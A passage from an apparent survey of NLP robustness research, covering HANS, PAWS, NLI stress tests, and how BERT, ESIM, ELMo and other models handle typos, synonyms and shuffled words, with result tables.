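- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
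- **Constituent:** assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 sets of words, making 30,000 pairs. The nouns and verbs are plausible in any combination, so a model can't get answers right just by treating events like "The actor danced" as unlikely. Every verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns that the templates need. HANS has two answers, "follows" and "doesn't follow", and the second covers both "contradiction" and "neutral". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

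They trained four models on MNLI. The decomposable attention model matches each word with similar words in the other sentence and has no information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence with LSTMs in both directions. SPINN combines words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, following a grammatical tree supplied with the input. The fourth model is standard BERT. The last three columns below give accuracy on the pairs where the heuristic is wrong.

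| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models scored at least 93% on the pairs where the heuristic is right, but far below the 50% that guessing would get on the misleading pairs, because they answered "follows" to almost everything. BERT did best on two of the heuristics and SPINN on the third. SPINN's tree may have helped it there, because "the actor danced" isn't a unit in the tree for "The doctor near the actor danced". Across all of HANS, BERT averaged 55% and the other three about 50%.

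BERT's few correct answers came from particular constructions. It got 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" doesn't imply that the presidents saw the tourists, and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it was right about half the time on whether the sentence implies that the doctor resigned, but never on whether it implies that the lawyer danced.

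People find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "follows" (75%) or "doesn't follow" (77%), whereas the models made nearly all their errors on "doesn't follow" pairs.

BERT can probably tell a subject from an object, despite scoring 0% on swaps. Earlier work had found that the same pretrained BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen conclude that the information was available to the model but that training on MNLI did little to encourage its use.

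Their retraining experiment supports this. They added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT had outscored ESIM before, but now both scored 100%, to the nearest percentage point, on all three misleading parts. The decomposable attention model scored only 26% on lexical overlap, as expected of a model that doesn't represent word order.

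A model could get 100% by memorising the templates, so they also retrained with some of the 30 templates left out and tested on those. In this test, BERT averaged 56% on the 15 templates where the heuristic misleads, compared with 35% for ESIM and 34% for SPINN. Results varied widely between templates. BERT got 93% and ESIM 4% on sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", but ESIM got 100% and BERT 17% on main clauses that follow an "unless" clause. All three models got 100% on swapped subjects and objects, and 0% on passives. BERT seems to have carried over more of what it learned to new constructions, though this comes from one run per model.

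### A hundred copies of BERT

A single fine-tuning run is weak evidence for any claim about HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but their HANS scores differed greatly.

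| Pairs where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All subsequence pairs | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| All constituent pairs | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The BERT copy in the original HANS comparison, which scored 16% on lexical overlap and 0% on swaps, was therefore rather unlucky. A different order of training examples could have produced a copy that got most of the swaps right. Still, even the worst of the 100 copies did better on lexical overlap than ESIM had, though the best did only slightly better than guessing. On subsequences, BERT's mean of 5% is no better than SPINN's single result of 6%.

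The design of the test contributes to this variation. If $c_i$ is 1 when a model gets item $i$ right and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of its accuracy over $N$ items is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\right].$$

If a model's errors on the 5,000 misleading lexical overlap pairs were independent, the second sum (the covariance term) would be zero and the standard deviation between copies could be at most 0.7 points, but it was 12. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) traced most of the instability on such test sets to the covariance term. Pairs from one template are so alike that a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so HANS's 30,000 pairs amount to far fewer independent questions.

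The copies also differ in how they solve the task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that treats a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The two groups lie in separate "basins", regions of the space of possible weights where training error is low. Ordinary MNLI scores don't show which basin a copy is in.

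Zhou and colleagues trained each of their models ten times, on SNLI and MNLI together, so their comparison is better than the original one. On the whole of HANS, ESIM averaged 49.9%, the standard BERT 62.3%, BERT-large 72.4% and RoBERTa-large 75.9%. If RoBERTa-large got nearly all of the easy half right, as BERT did, it got about half of the misleading pairs right, which is much better than BERT but no better than guessing. Pretrained encoders may learn more from the few counterexamples in the training data. Giving ESIM pretrained ELMo vectors raised its average only to 50.1%.

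### PAWS

PAWS tests paraphrase identification much as HANS tests inference. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings, and ordinary training data contain few such pairs. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to produce them in large numbers.

The first method swaps words. A program labels each word with its part of speech and each name with its type, so that "New York" and "Florida" are both locations. The sequence of labels becomes a template, and the program refills it with the same words, putting each one only where its label allows. A language model scores the candidates as the program goes along. If $s$ is the original sentence and $s'$ the best rearrangement, the program keeps the pair when

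$$\log P(s') \ge \log P(s) - 3,$$

which removes rearrangements that make unlikely English. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable pair.

Swapping usually changes the meaning, so swapping alone would produce mostly non-paraphrases. The second method, back translation, produces mostly paraphrases. It translates a sentence into German and back into English, with five alternatives at each step, and keeps results that use nearly the same words, favouring those in a different order. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". People corrected or rejected bad sentences from the swapping method, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

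They made one set of pairs from Quora questions by swapping alone, and a larger set from Wikipedia by both methods. For the Quora set, they first trained six models on ordinary Quora pairs, then trained them again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added. The simplest model, "bag of words", compares the sentences' words and two-word phrases. The BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions to turn it into a vector, then compares the two sentences' vectors.

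| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS, after ordinary training | PAWS, after adding PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

After ordinary training, BERT scores slightly below the BiLSTM and five points below ESIM. But only 31.3% of the Quora PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that calls every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. All six models are close to that, so their order means very little. BERT is ahead of ESIM, 35.1 to 26.9, on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a pair a paraphrase. A random ranking would get about 31 on that measure.

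A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. The BiLSTM, ESIM and decomposable attention all scored below that even after training on PAWS, although their scores rose by 23 to 34 points. Some of that rise may only come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often. Only BERT and DIIN clearly learned the task.

DIIN is the most informative of the six because it has no pretrained encoder. It starts from fixed GloVe vectors, compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other, and applies convolutional filters to the resulting grid. It has 590,000 parameters, compared with more than 100 million in BERT, and after the same training it scored 1.2 points lower than BERT. With only 677 test pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The two models also learned at a similar rate. Their areas under the curve rose from about 30 to 74 after training on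 6,000 PAWS pairs.

On PAWS, BERT doesn't hold up any better than earlier models when its training hasn't prepared it for the change. It learns quickly from examples, but DIIN learns just as quickly, so the ability doesn't require pretraining. BERT and DIIN both take account of context and compare words across the two sentences. The decomposable attention model doesn't take account of context, while the BiLSTM and this version of ESIM don't compare words across the sentences. Zhang and colleagues describe ESIM without the attention between sentences that the original has.

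The results on Wikipedia pairs fit this explanation. BERT scored 90.4% and DIIN 88.6%, well ahead of the BiLSTM at 71.1% and ESIM at 67.2%. Decomposable attention scored 57.1%, barely more than a model that always predicts "no". Zhang and colleagues then replaced its word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, which supplies context, and its score rose to 68.6%. Training this combined model first on 656,000 automatically labeled pairs raised its score to 88.8%, close to BERT's 91.9% after the same extra training.

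Adding PAWS pairs to the training data didn't reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora questions, which stayed at 90.5%. It also improved results on other text, at least for DIIN. DIIN's area under the curve on the Wikipedia pairs was 46.0 after training on Quora data without PAWS pairs, 70.5 when that data included them, and 92.9 after training on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia.

### Replacing one word

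HANS and PAWS mostly keep the words and change their arrangement. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) instead replaces a single word or short phrase in a sentence. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". In SNLI, the two sentences of a pair describe the same event, so the saxophone and guitar sentences contradict each other. If the replacement is a synonym, the second sentence follows from the first.

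Glockner and colleagues made 8,193 such pairs from sentences in SNLI's training set, using only replacement words that also appear there. Three crowd workers checked each pair. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, higher than on SNLI itself. But after training on SNLI, ESIM fell from 87.9% on the ordinary test to 65.6% on the new one, and decomposable attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%.

Part of the problem is that fixed word vectors are similar even for words that rule each other out, such as "Mexico" and "Peru". Decomposable attention, which doesn't adjust its word vectors during training, got 46.2% right when the two words' vectors were moderately similar and 20.2% when they were almost the same. ESIM does adjust them, but only for words that appear often enough in training. It scored 40.2% on word pairs that appeared in no contradiction in the training data and 98.5% on pairs that appeared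 in at least 100.

Glockner and colleagues didn't test BERT, but Zhou and colleagues did, with ten runs of each model trained on SNLI and MNLI together.

| Model | Ordinary SNLI test | One word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.3 | 78.5 |
| ESIM with ELMo vectors | 88.8 | 83.2 |
| BERT | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 97.5 |

ESIM loses ten points, while BERT loses none. This is one of the clearest advantages for pretrained encoders on any altered test. Pretraining plausibly explains it, since it exposes the model to far more uses of each word than SNLI does. A hand-built dictionary can supply some of the same knowledge. KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives word relations from WordNet, scored 83.5% after training on SNLI alone.

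However, contradictions make up 87% of the set, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would beat ESIM. Training on SNLI gives a model no reason to do that, because the three standard labels are about equally common there. But a model that tends to answer "contradiction" would still look better on this set than it is.

The two sentences in these pairs share nearly all their words, so a model that relied on overlap alone would answer "follows" and get most of them wrong. BERT scored 95.5%, so its errors on HANS can't come from overlap alone. It detects a changed noun or adjective, but often misses a change in how the same words relate to one another. Pretrained encoders can also fail when a small word alters a sentence's logic. When Li and colleagues added "may" to the first sentence of MNLI pairs, as in "Alice may be driving a car", RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 15.1%.

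### Stress tests for inference

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, wrote programs that generate more sentence pairs like those a strong LSTM model got wrong on MNLI. Three of their tests add a clause that is always true, so the right answer doesn't change. The "word overlap" test adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, which lowers the proportion of words the two sentences share. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence. The length test adds "and true is true" to the first sentence five times.

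Two further tests measure knowledge. In the antonym test, the second sentence replaces a word from the first with its opposite, so "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story", and the correct answer is always "contradiction". The number test uses pairs such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement".

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran these tests on the large versions of three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They compared them with a plain BiLSTM and a stack of several BiLSTMs. The stacked model's errors had inspired the tests.

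| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Antonyms | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 64.6 | 56.8 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

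The pretrained encoders have the highest accuracy on every test, but they don't have the smallest drop on word overlap and negation. On word overlap, BERT lost 24.8 points and the plain BiLSTM lost 13.2, or 28.8% and 18.8% of their starting accuracy. The meaningless extra clause cut BERT's lead over the BiLSTM from 16 points to four. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. The standard BERT was about eight points ahead of ESIM on ordinary MNLI pairs, but on word overlap it scored 59.6% and ESIM scored 58.0%.

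The models' errors have no obvious common pattern. On both of these tests, most of BERT's errors were "neutral" answers when the second sentence does follow from the first, perhaps because it treated the added clause as new information. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake. XLNet lost about 20% of its accuracy when the second sentence ended with one "and true is true", but recovered nearly all of it when the clause appeared five times.

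BERT lost two points on the length test and the BiLSTM lost more than 20, but pretraining may not explain the gap. In the runs by Zhou and colleagues, ESIM, which has no pretrained encoder, lost only 2.8 points, while the standard BERT lost 3.1. The two BiLSTM models compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, so five extra clauses can crowd out the rest of the sentence. ESIM compares the sentences word by word with attention, which probably explains its smaller drop.

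BERT's lead on antonyms also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It beat the BiLSTMs by about 50 points, but in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, ESIM got 53.2% and the standard BERT 65.0%. ESIM was trained on both SNLI and MNLI in that comparison, so attention may not be the only reason it did so much better than the BiLSTMs.

On the numbers test, the earlier models do no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues found averages of 21.0% for ESIM, 39.0% for the standard BERT and 61.3% for RoBERTa-large. These scores are among the least stable, with a standard deviation of nearly four points across runs of BERT and more than five across runs of RoBERTa-large.

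### Later models on HANS and MNLI

Large language models do much better on HANS, without any fine-tuning on inference pairs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, got 82% from GPT-4o using a prompt with no examples. The standard BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged 52% over ten runs. GPT-4o scored higher than the crowd workers in 2019 but well below the linguists. HANS has been public since 2019, so its templates may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

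A higher score on HANS can also come from a greater tendency to answer "no". When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerate small differences in wording, which makes the model more likely to decide that one sentence doesn't follow from the other. This helps on HANS, where almost all of fine-tuned models' errors are wrong "yes" answers, but lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs.

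GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 82% is a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would score, and the 2019 PAWS results are an even poorer one. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives newer figures for ordinary MNLI pairs. A fine-tuned RoBERTa of the standard size scored 87.8%, ahead of GPT-4o (81.5%), Mistral Large 3 (80.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (74.2%), none of which were fine-tuned for the task. GPT-4o's score there is almost ten points lower than the one Min and colleagues reported, so the prompt and scoring method evidently matter a lot. RoBERTa may lead partly because it picked up habits of MNLI's crowd workers in fine-tuning, including the word overlap that HANS penalises.

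## Spelling errors, dropped words and shuffled order

Typing errors usually don't change a sentence's meaning, unlike the small changes in HANS and PAWS. A program can add typos, drop words or swap in synonyms at random, without using any information about the model, so these tests most closely resemble the mistakes people make in ordinary writing.

### What a typo does inside each model

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review with the words "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience". Their program changes "inspire" to "inspird".

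A word-level LSTM receives "inspird" as the unknown-word marker. It updates its hidden state with the marker's vector, then processes the next word, "reaction". The misspelling therefore affects only one word of the input.

BERT's tokenizer splits a word by taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then doing the same with what remains. It splits "inspird", a misspelling of "inspired", into "ins", "pi" and "rd". BERT has a vector for each piece, learned from other words that contain it, and these vectors probably have little to do with the meaning of "inspired". The self-attention layers then mix these vectors into those of the neighbouring words.

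So the LSTM gets no information about a misspelled word, while BERT may get wrong information. But BERT can often infer the intended word from context, and some typos leave most of the word recognisable. Sun and colleagues found that hitting the wrong key did the most harm and adding extra letters did the least, probably because a misspelling such as "applee" can still contain the piece "apple".

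Cutting words into pieces still seems to work better for BERT than the alternatives. In a similar case from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), BERT's tokenizer splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". But performance fell further when the paper replaced that tokenizer with one that kept misspelt words whole, or with one that cut them into short runs of letters. BERT had learned its vectors with the original tokenizer, so the test doesn't show how a model pretrained on letters would do.

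### Typos made at random

The stress tests for inference include a spelling test. Naik and colleagues picked one word at random from the second sentence of each MNLI pair and either swapped two neighbouring letters or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Aspillaga and colleagues ran this test on the same five models as before.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI | One typo | Drop in points | Relative drop |
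|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 7.4% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 51.1 | 23.1 | 31.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 79.5 | 6.5 | 7.6% |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 83.5 | 5.7 | 6.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 85.3 | 4.7 | 5.2% |

The plain BiLSTM lost slightly less than BERT, while the stacked BiLSTM lost four times as much as the plain one. The two recurrent models therefore differed much more from each other than the plain BiLSTM did from BERT.

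Aspillaga and colleagues also ran a harsher test on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. They altered every word of the passage and left the question unchanged. The earlier model they tested was Match-LSTM, which compares the words of the question with those of the passage. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right phrase.

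| Change to every word | Match-LSTM | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Misspellings that people really made | 19.7 | 47.7 | 54.9 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 17.8 | 33.8 | 46.1 |
| Middle letters shuffled | 20.2 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| One letter replaced by a nearby key | 9.4 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| All letters shuffled | 4.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

BERT's advantage is clearest on real misspellings, where it lost 42% of its original score and Match-LSTM lost 68%. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text contained many of the same misspellings, so the pretrained models had already learned something about them. When the middle letters of words were shuffled, which seldom happens in real text, BERT lost 65% and Match-LSTM 67%. On swapped letters, BERT lost more points than Match-LSTM (48.7 against 43.0) but a smaller share of its score (59%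 against 71%).

### The worst typo in the sentence

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, searched for typos that mislead a model, since random typos often land on words that hardly matter. For each film review, labelled positive or negative, they tried every possible one-letter edit until the model changed its answer. They swapped, dropped, added or replaced letters, but did not change the first or last letter of a word, words of fewer than four letters or very common words. When people read 50 reviews that had fooled a model, they found that 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

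Three of the models are BiLSTMs, which take whole words, single characters or both as input. The last column gives accuracy after one edit when a separate network first tries to correct the misspelt words.

| Model | No edit | One edit | Two edits | One edit, with spelling repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 | 63.2 |
| BiLSTM, characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 55.2 |
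| BiLSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 | 61.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 75.0 |

One letter cost BERT 44.5 points and the word-level BiLSTM 20.6, which left BERT 13 points behind a model it had beaten by 11.

Pruthi and colleagues trace this to the number of different inputs that the search can produce. There are about 150 ways to add a letter inside a seven-letter word. To a word-level model, nearly all of them are the same unknown marker, so the search can do little more than choose which word to delete. BERT may receive a different set of pieces for each one. Suppose that every distinct input has an independent chance $q$ of changing the model's answer. A search through $m$ distinct inputs then succeeds with probability

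$$1-(1-q)^m .$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is about 10% for ten inputs and 87% for two hundred. A model can therefore handle a typical typo well and still fail against a search. The results for each type of edit fit this account. When the search could only swap letters, which gave it few options, BERT scored 64.1% and the word-level BiLSTM 64.3%. When it could add letters, BERT scored 46.2% and the BiLSTM 60.0%.

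The repair network predicts each intended word from the first and last letters of the word as typed, the unordered set of letters between them, and the rest of the sentence. If it can't identify a word, it substitutes "a". With this network in front, BERT regained a 12-point lead over the word-level BiLSTM, about the same as on clean reviews, so its weakness here is mostly in how it processes misspelt words. A more accurate version of the repair network, which fell back on a larger vocabulary and so replaced fewer words with "a", protected BERT slightly less well (73.0%) because it gave the search more distinct outputs to exploit. Fine-tuning BERT on reviews with random typos gave a score of 41.0%, below the unprotected model's 45.8%.

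Sun and colleagues measured how much the effect of a typo depends on which word contains it. BERT's accuracy on clean film reviews was 92.9%. It fell to 69.0% with one typo in the word that most influenced its answer, but only to 86.1% with one in a random word. Ten typos in the least influential words lowered it only to 83.9%, while ten in random words lowered it to 39.3%. With only two possible answers, random noise alone shouldn't push accuracy that far below 50%. Their program apparently picks the word at random but then tries several misspellings and keeps a damaging one, so even the "random" figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

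They also tested a recurrent network with GloVe vectors on the typos chosen against BERT. After one typo, the recurrent network's score fell from 85.4% to 79.0%, while BERT's fell to 70.3%. The comparison is unfair to BERT because no typos were chosen against the recurrent network.

### ELMo and three transformers under fourteen changes

In all these comparisons, the recurrent models had no pretraining beyond their word vectors, unlike ELMo, whose LSTMs were pretrained. ELMo also builds each word's vector from its characters, so it doesn't need an unknown-word marker or word pieces.

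Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, compared ELMo with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on five tasks:

- sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC, 50 types)
- judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST)
- finding names in news stories (CoNLL-2003)
- rating how similar two sentences are (the STS benchmark)
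- finding the sentence that answers a question (WikiQA)

They trained every model on clean text, then changed the test sentences in seven ways at the letter level and seven at the word level. The letter changes insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter, change a letter's case, or substitute a common misspelling from a Wikipedia list. The word changes delete or repeat a word, replace words with synonyms, add or remove a negation, change a verb's number or tense, or reorder a few consecutive words.

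Deletions, synonyms and negations can change the correct label, so annotators checked these altered sentences, corrected labels where necessary and threw out nonsense until they had 200 usable examples per task. In a separate study, 20 people found that 94% of texts with letter changes, repeated words or changed verb forms were understandable and unchanged in meaning. Of the texts with the four other kinds of word change, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label before any filtering.

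The table gives each model's ordinary score and its average loss, in points, from one change per test item.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type, ordinary score | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| – loss, letters changed | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| – loss, words changed | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Film reviews, ordinary score | 92.2 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
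| – loss, letters changed | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| – loss, words changed | 11.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Names, ordinary score | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| – loss, letters changed | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| – loss, words changed | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Sentence similarity, ordinary score | 82.5 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| – loss, letters changed | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| – loss, words changed | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
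| Finding answers, ordinary score | 91.6 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 85.5 |
| – loss, letters changed | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| – loss, words changed | 8.8 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

ELMo lost the least from changed letters on all five tasks, and its lower starting scores don't fully explain this. On film reviews, its average score after a letter change was 76.4, slightly above all three transformers, despite starting 5 to 6 points below them. On question types, it finished level with RoBERTa and ahead of BERT, and on the other three tasks it finished a little behind.

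The size of the losses from letter changes is puzzling. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT lost 6.5 points on MNLI with one typo, but here it lost 12 to 17 on most tasks. Further typos added surprisingly little to the loss. On question types, BERT lost 15.8 points with one letter change and 18.3 with up to four.

The individual changes differ a great deal. These are the losses on question types:

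| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 13.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Letter replaced | 14.3 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| Common misspelling | 32.0 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| Upper or lower case changed | 12.1 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| Word deleted | 15.3 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Word repeated | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Synonym | 24.7 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| Words reordered | 15.9 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 21.9 |

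Common misspellings do the most damage to all four models, but on SQuAD, misspellings that people had actually made were the easiest for BERT. It isn't clear why these results differ. How much BERT loses when letter case changes depends on its version. Moradi and Samwald used one that distinguishes capitals, so it splits "OCTOPUS" and "octopus" into different pieces. The common "uncased" version converts all text to lower case first, so it would have lost nothing.

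ELMo did worst when words were reordered, losing 18 to 22 points on question types, film reviews and answers, compared with 15 to 17 for BERT and RoBERTa. Word order plausibly matters more to ELMo because it is built on LSTMs, which read one word after another. XLNet lost the least from reordering on all five tasks, probably because it was pretrained to predict the words of a text in many different orders.

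Replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT's scores by about 25 points on question types and film reviews, more than it lowered those of RoBERTa and XLNet, which had more pretraining text. Some of the WordNet synonyms were odd, such as "valued rock" for "precious stone" in a question about which one is a form of pure carbon. Each task had only 200 examples, so each score has a standard error of about three points. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) replaced 20% of the words with synonyms and found that this did less harm than typos or shuffling. They tested two pretrained transformers that had extra training in comparing whole sentences, which may have helped with synonyms.

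Typos most likely hurt ELMo less than BERT because ELMo reads characters, although the models also differ in other ways, including ELMo's size and its use of LSTMs. A transformer that reads characters has the same advantage. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that builds each word's vector from its characters. On pairs of medical sentences, it was less than one point ahead of ordinary BERT on clean text and about five points ahead when 40% of the words had a typo. Both models improved when the training text also had typos, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. But the BiLSTM that read only characters did very badly in the tests by Pruthi and colleagues. Reading characters seems to help with random typos but hurt against a search for misspellings that fool the model, because every misspelling can give the model a different input.

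### BERT, GPT-2 and T5

Transformers also differ from one another in how well they hold up. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks, using eight kinds of change to the test sentences. T5 has an encoder like BERT's and a second part that writes text. GPT-2 kept the largest share of its original score overall, followed by T5 and then BERT. Changing letters and dropping nouns or verbs did the most harm.

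GPT-2's lead is partly an effect of this measure. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, GPT-2 kept 97% of its accuracy when about one letter in ten was changed, while T5 kept 65% and BERT 43%. But GPT-2 started at 72%, and answering "paraphrase" every time gets about two thirds right, so it had little accuracy above that level to lose. BERT fell from 83% to about 36%, roughly what it would get by never answering "paraphrase". On film reviews, all three models started above 91% and kept 84% to 86% of that accuracy.

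In CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT kept 5% of its CoLA score when the verbs were missing. A sentence without its verb is usually ungrammatical, so a model that changes its answer is often right, even though its score drops.

### Shuffled sentences

The same scoring problem is worse when all the words are shuffled. The shuffled sentence often has no particular meaning, and a model that still gives its original answer with high confidence evidently makes little use of how the words fit together.

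In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in sentences that each model had classified correctly and counted how often its answer stayed the same. They used film reviews with two labels and TREC questions with six. ULMFiT is an LSTM that, like BERT, learns from a large body of text before fine-tuning.

| Model | Reviews, ordinary accuracy | Reviews, same answer after shuffling | Questions, ordinary accuracy | Questions, same answer after shuffling |
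|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 79.5 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| LSTM | 80.3 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 94.2 |
| ULMFiT | 85.8 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 71.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.5 | 83.0 | 95.0 | 66.5 |

Shuffling the words barely changed the plain LSTM's answers, even though it is designed to process words in order. ULMFiT is also recurrent but behaved much like BERT, which suggests that their sensitivity to order comes from pretraining rather than from the transformer. Keeping the same answer on a shuffled review isn't necessarily a fault, since words like "rare", "entertainment" and "education" still sound like praise when jumbled. The models' confidence is harder to defend, because the median probability they gave their answer was above 0.85 in most cases, even on shuffled text.

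Taware and colleagues then added shuffled sentences to the training data with a separate label. BERT and ULMFiT recognised 92% to 98% of the shuffled test sentences. The LSTM recognised 33% of the shuffled reviews and 28% of the shuffled questions, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 12 points. The few thousand training examples weren't enough for the LSTM to learn English word order, which the other two models had learned during pretraining.

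Inference is a stricter test of sensitivity to word order, because the answer often depends on who did what to whom. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained six models on MNLI and shuffled both sentences of each test pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original place. The models included DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT, BART, a pretrained transformer that has both an encoder and a decoder, and InferSent, a BiLSTM that turns each sentence into one vector.

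| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shufflings answered correctly, for pairs it first got right | Pairs with at least one correct answer in 100 shufflings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 70.7 | 98.7 |
| BART-large | 90.2 | 68.9 | 98.9 |
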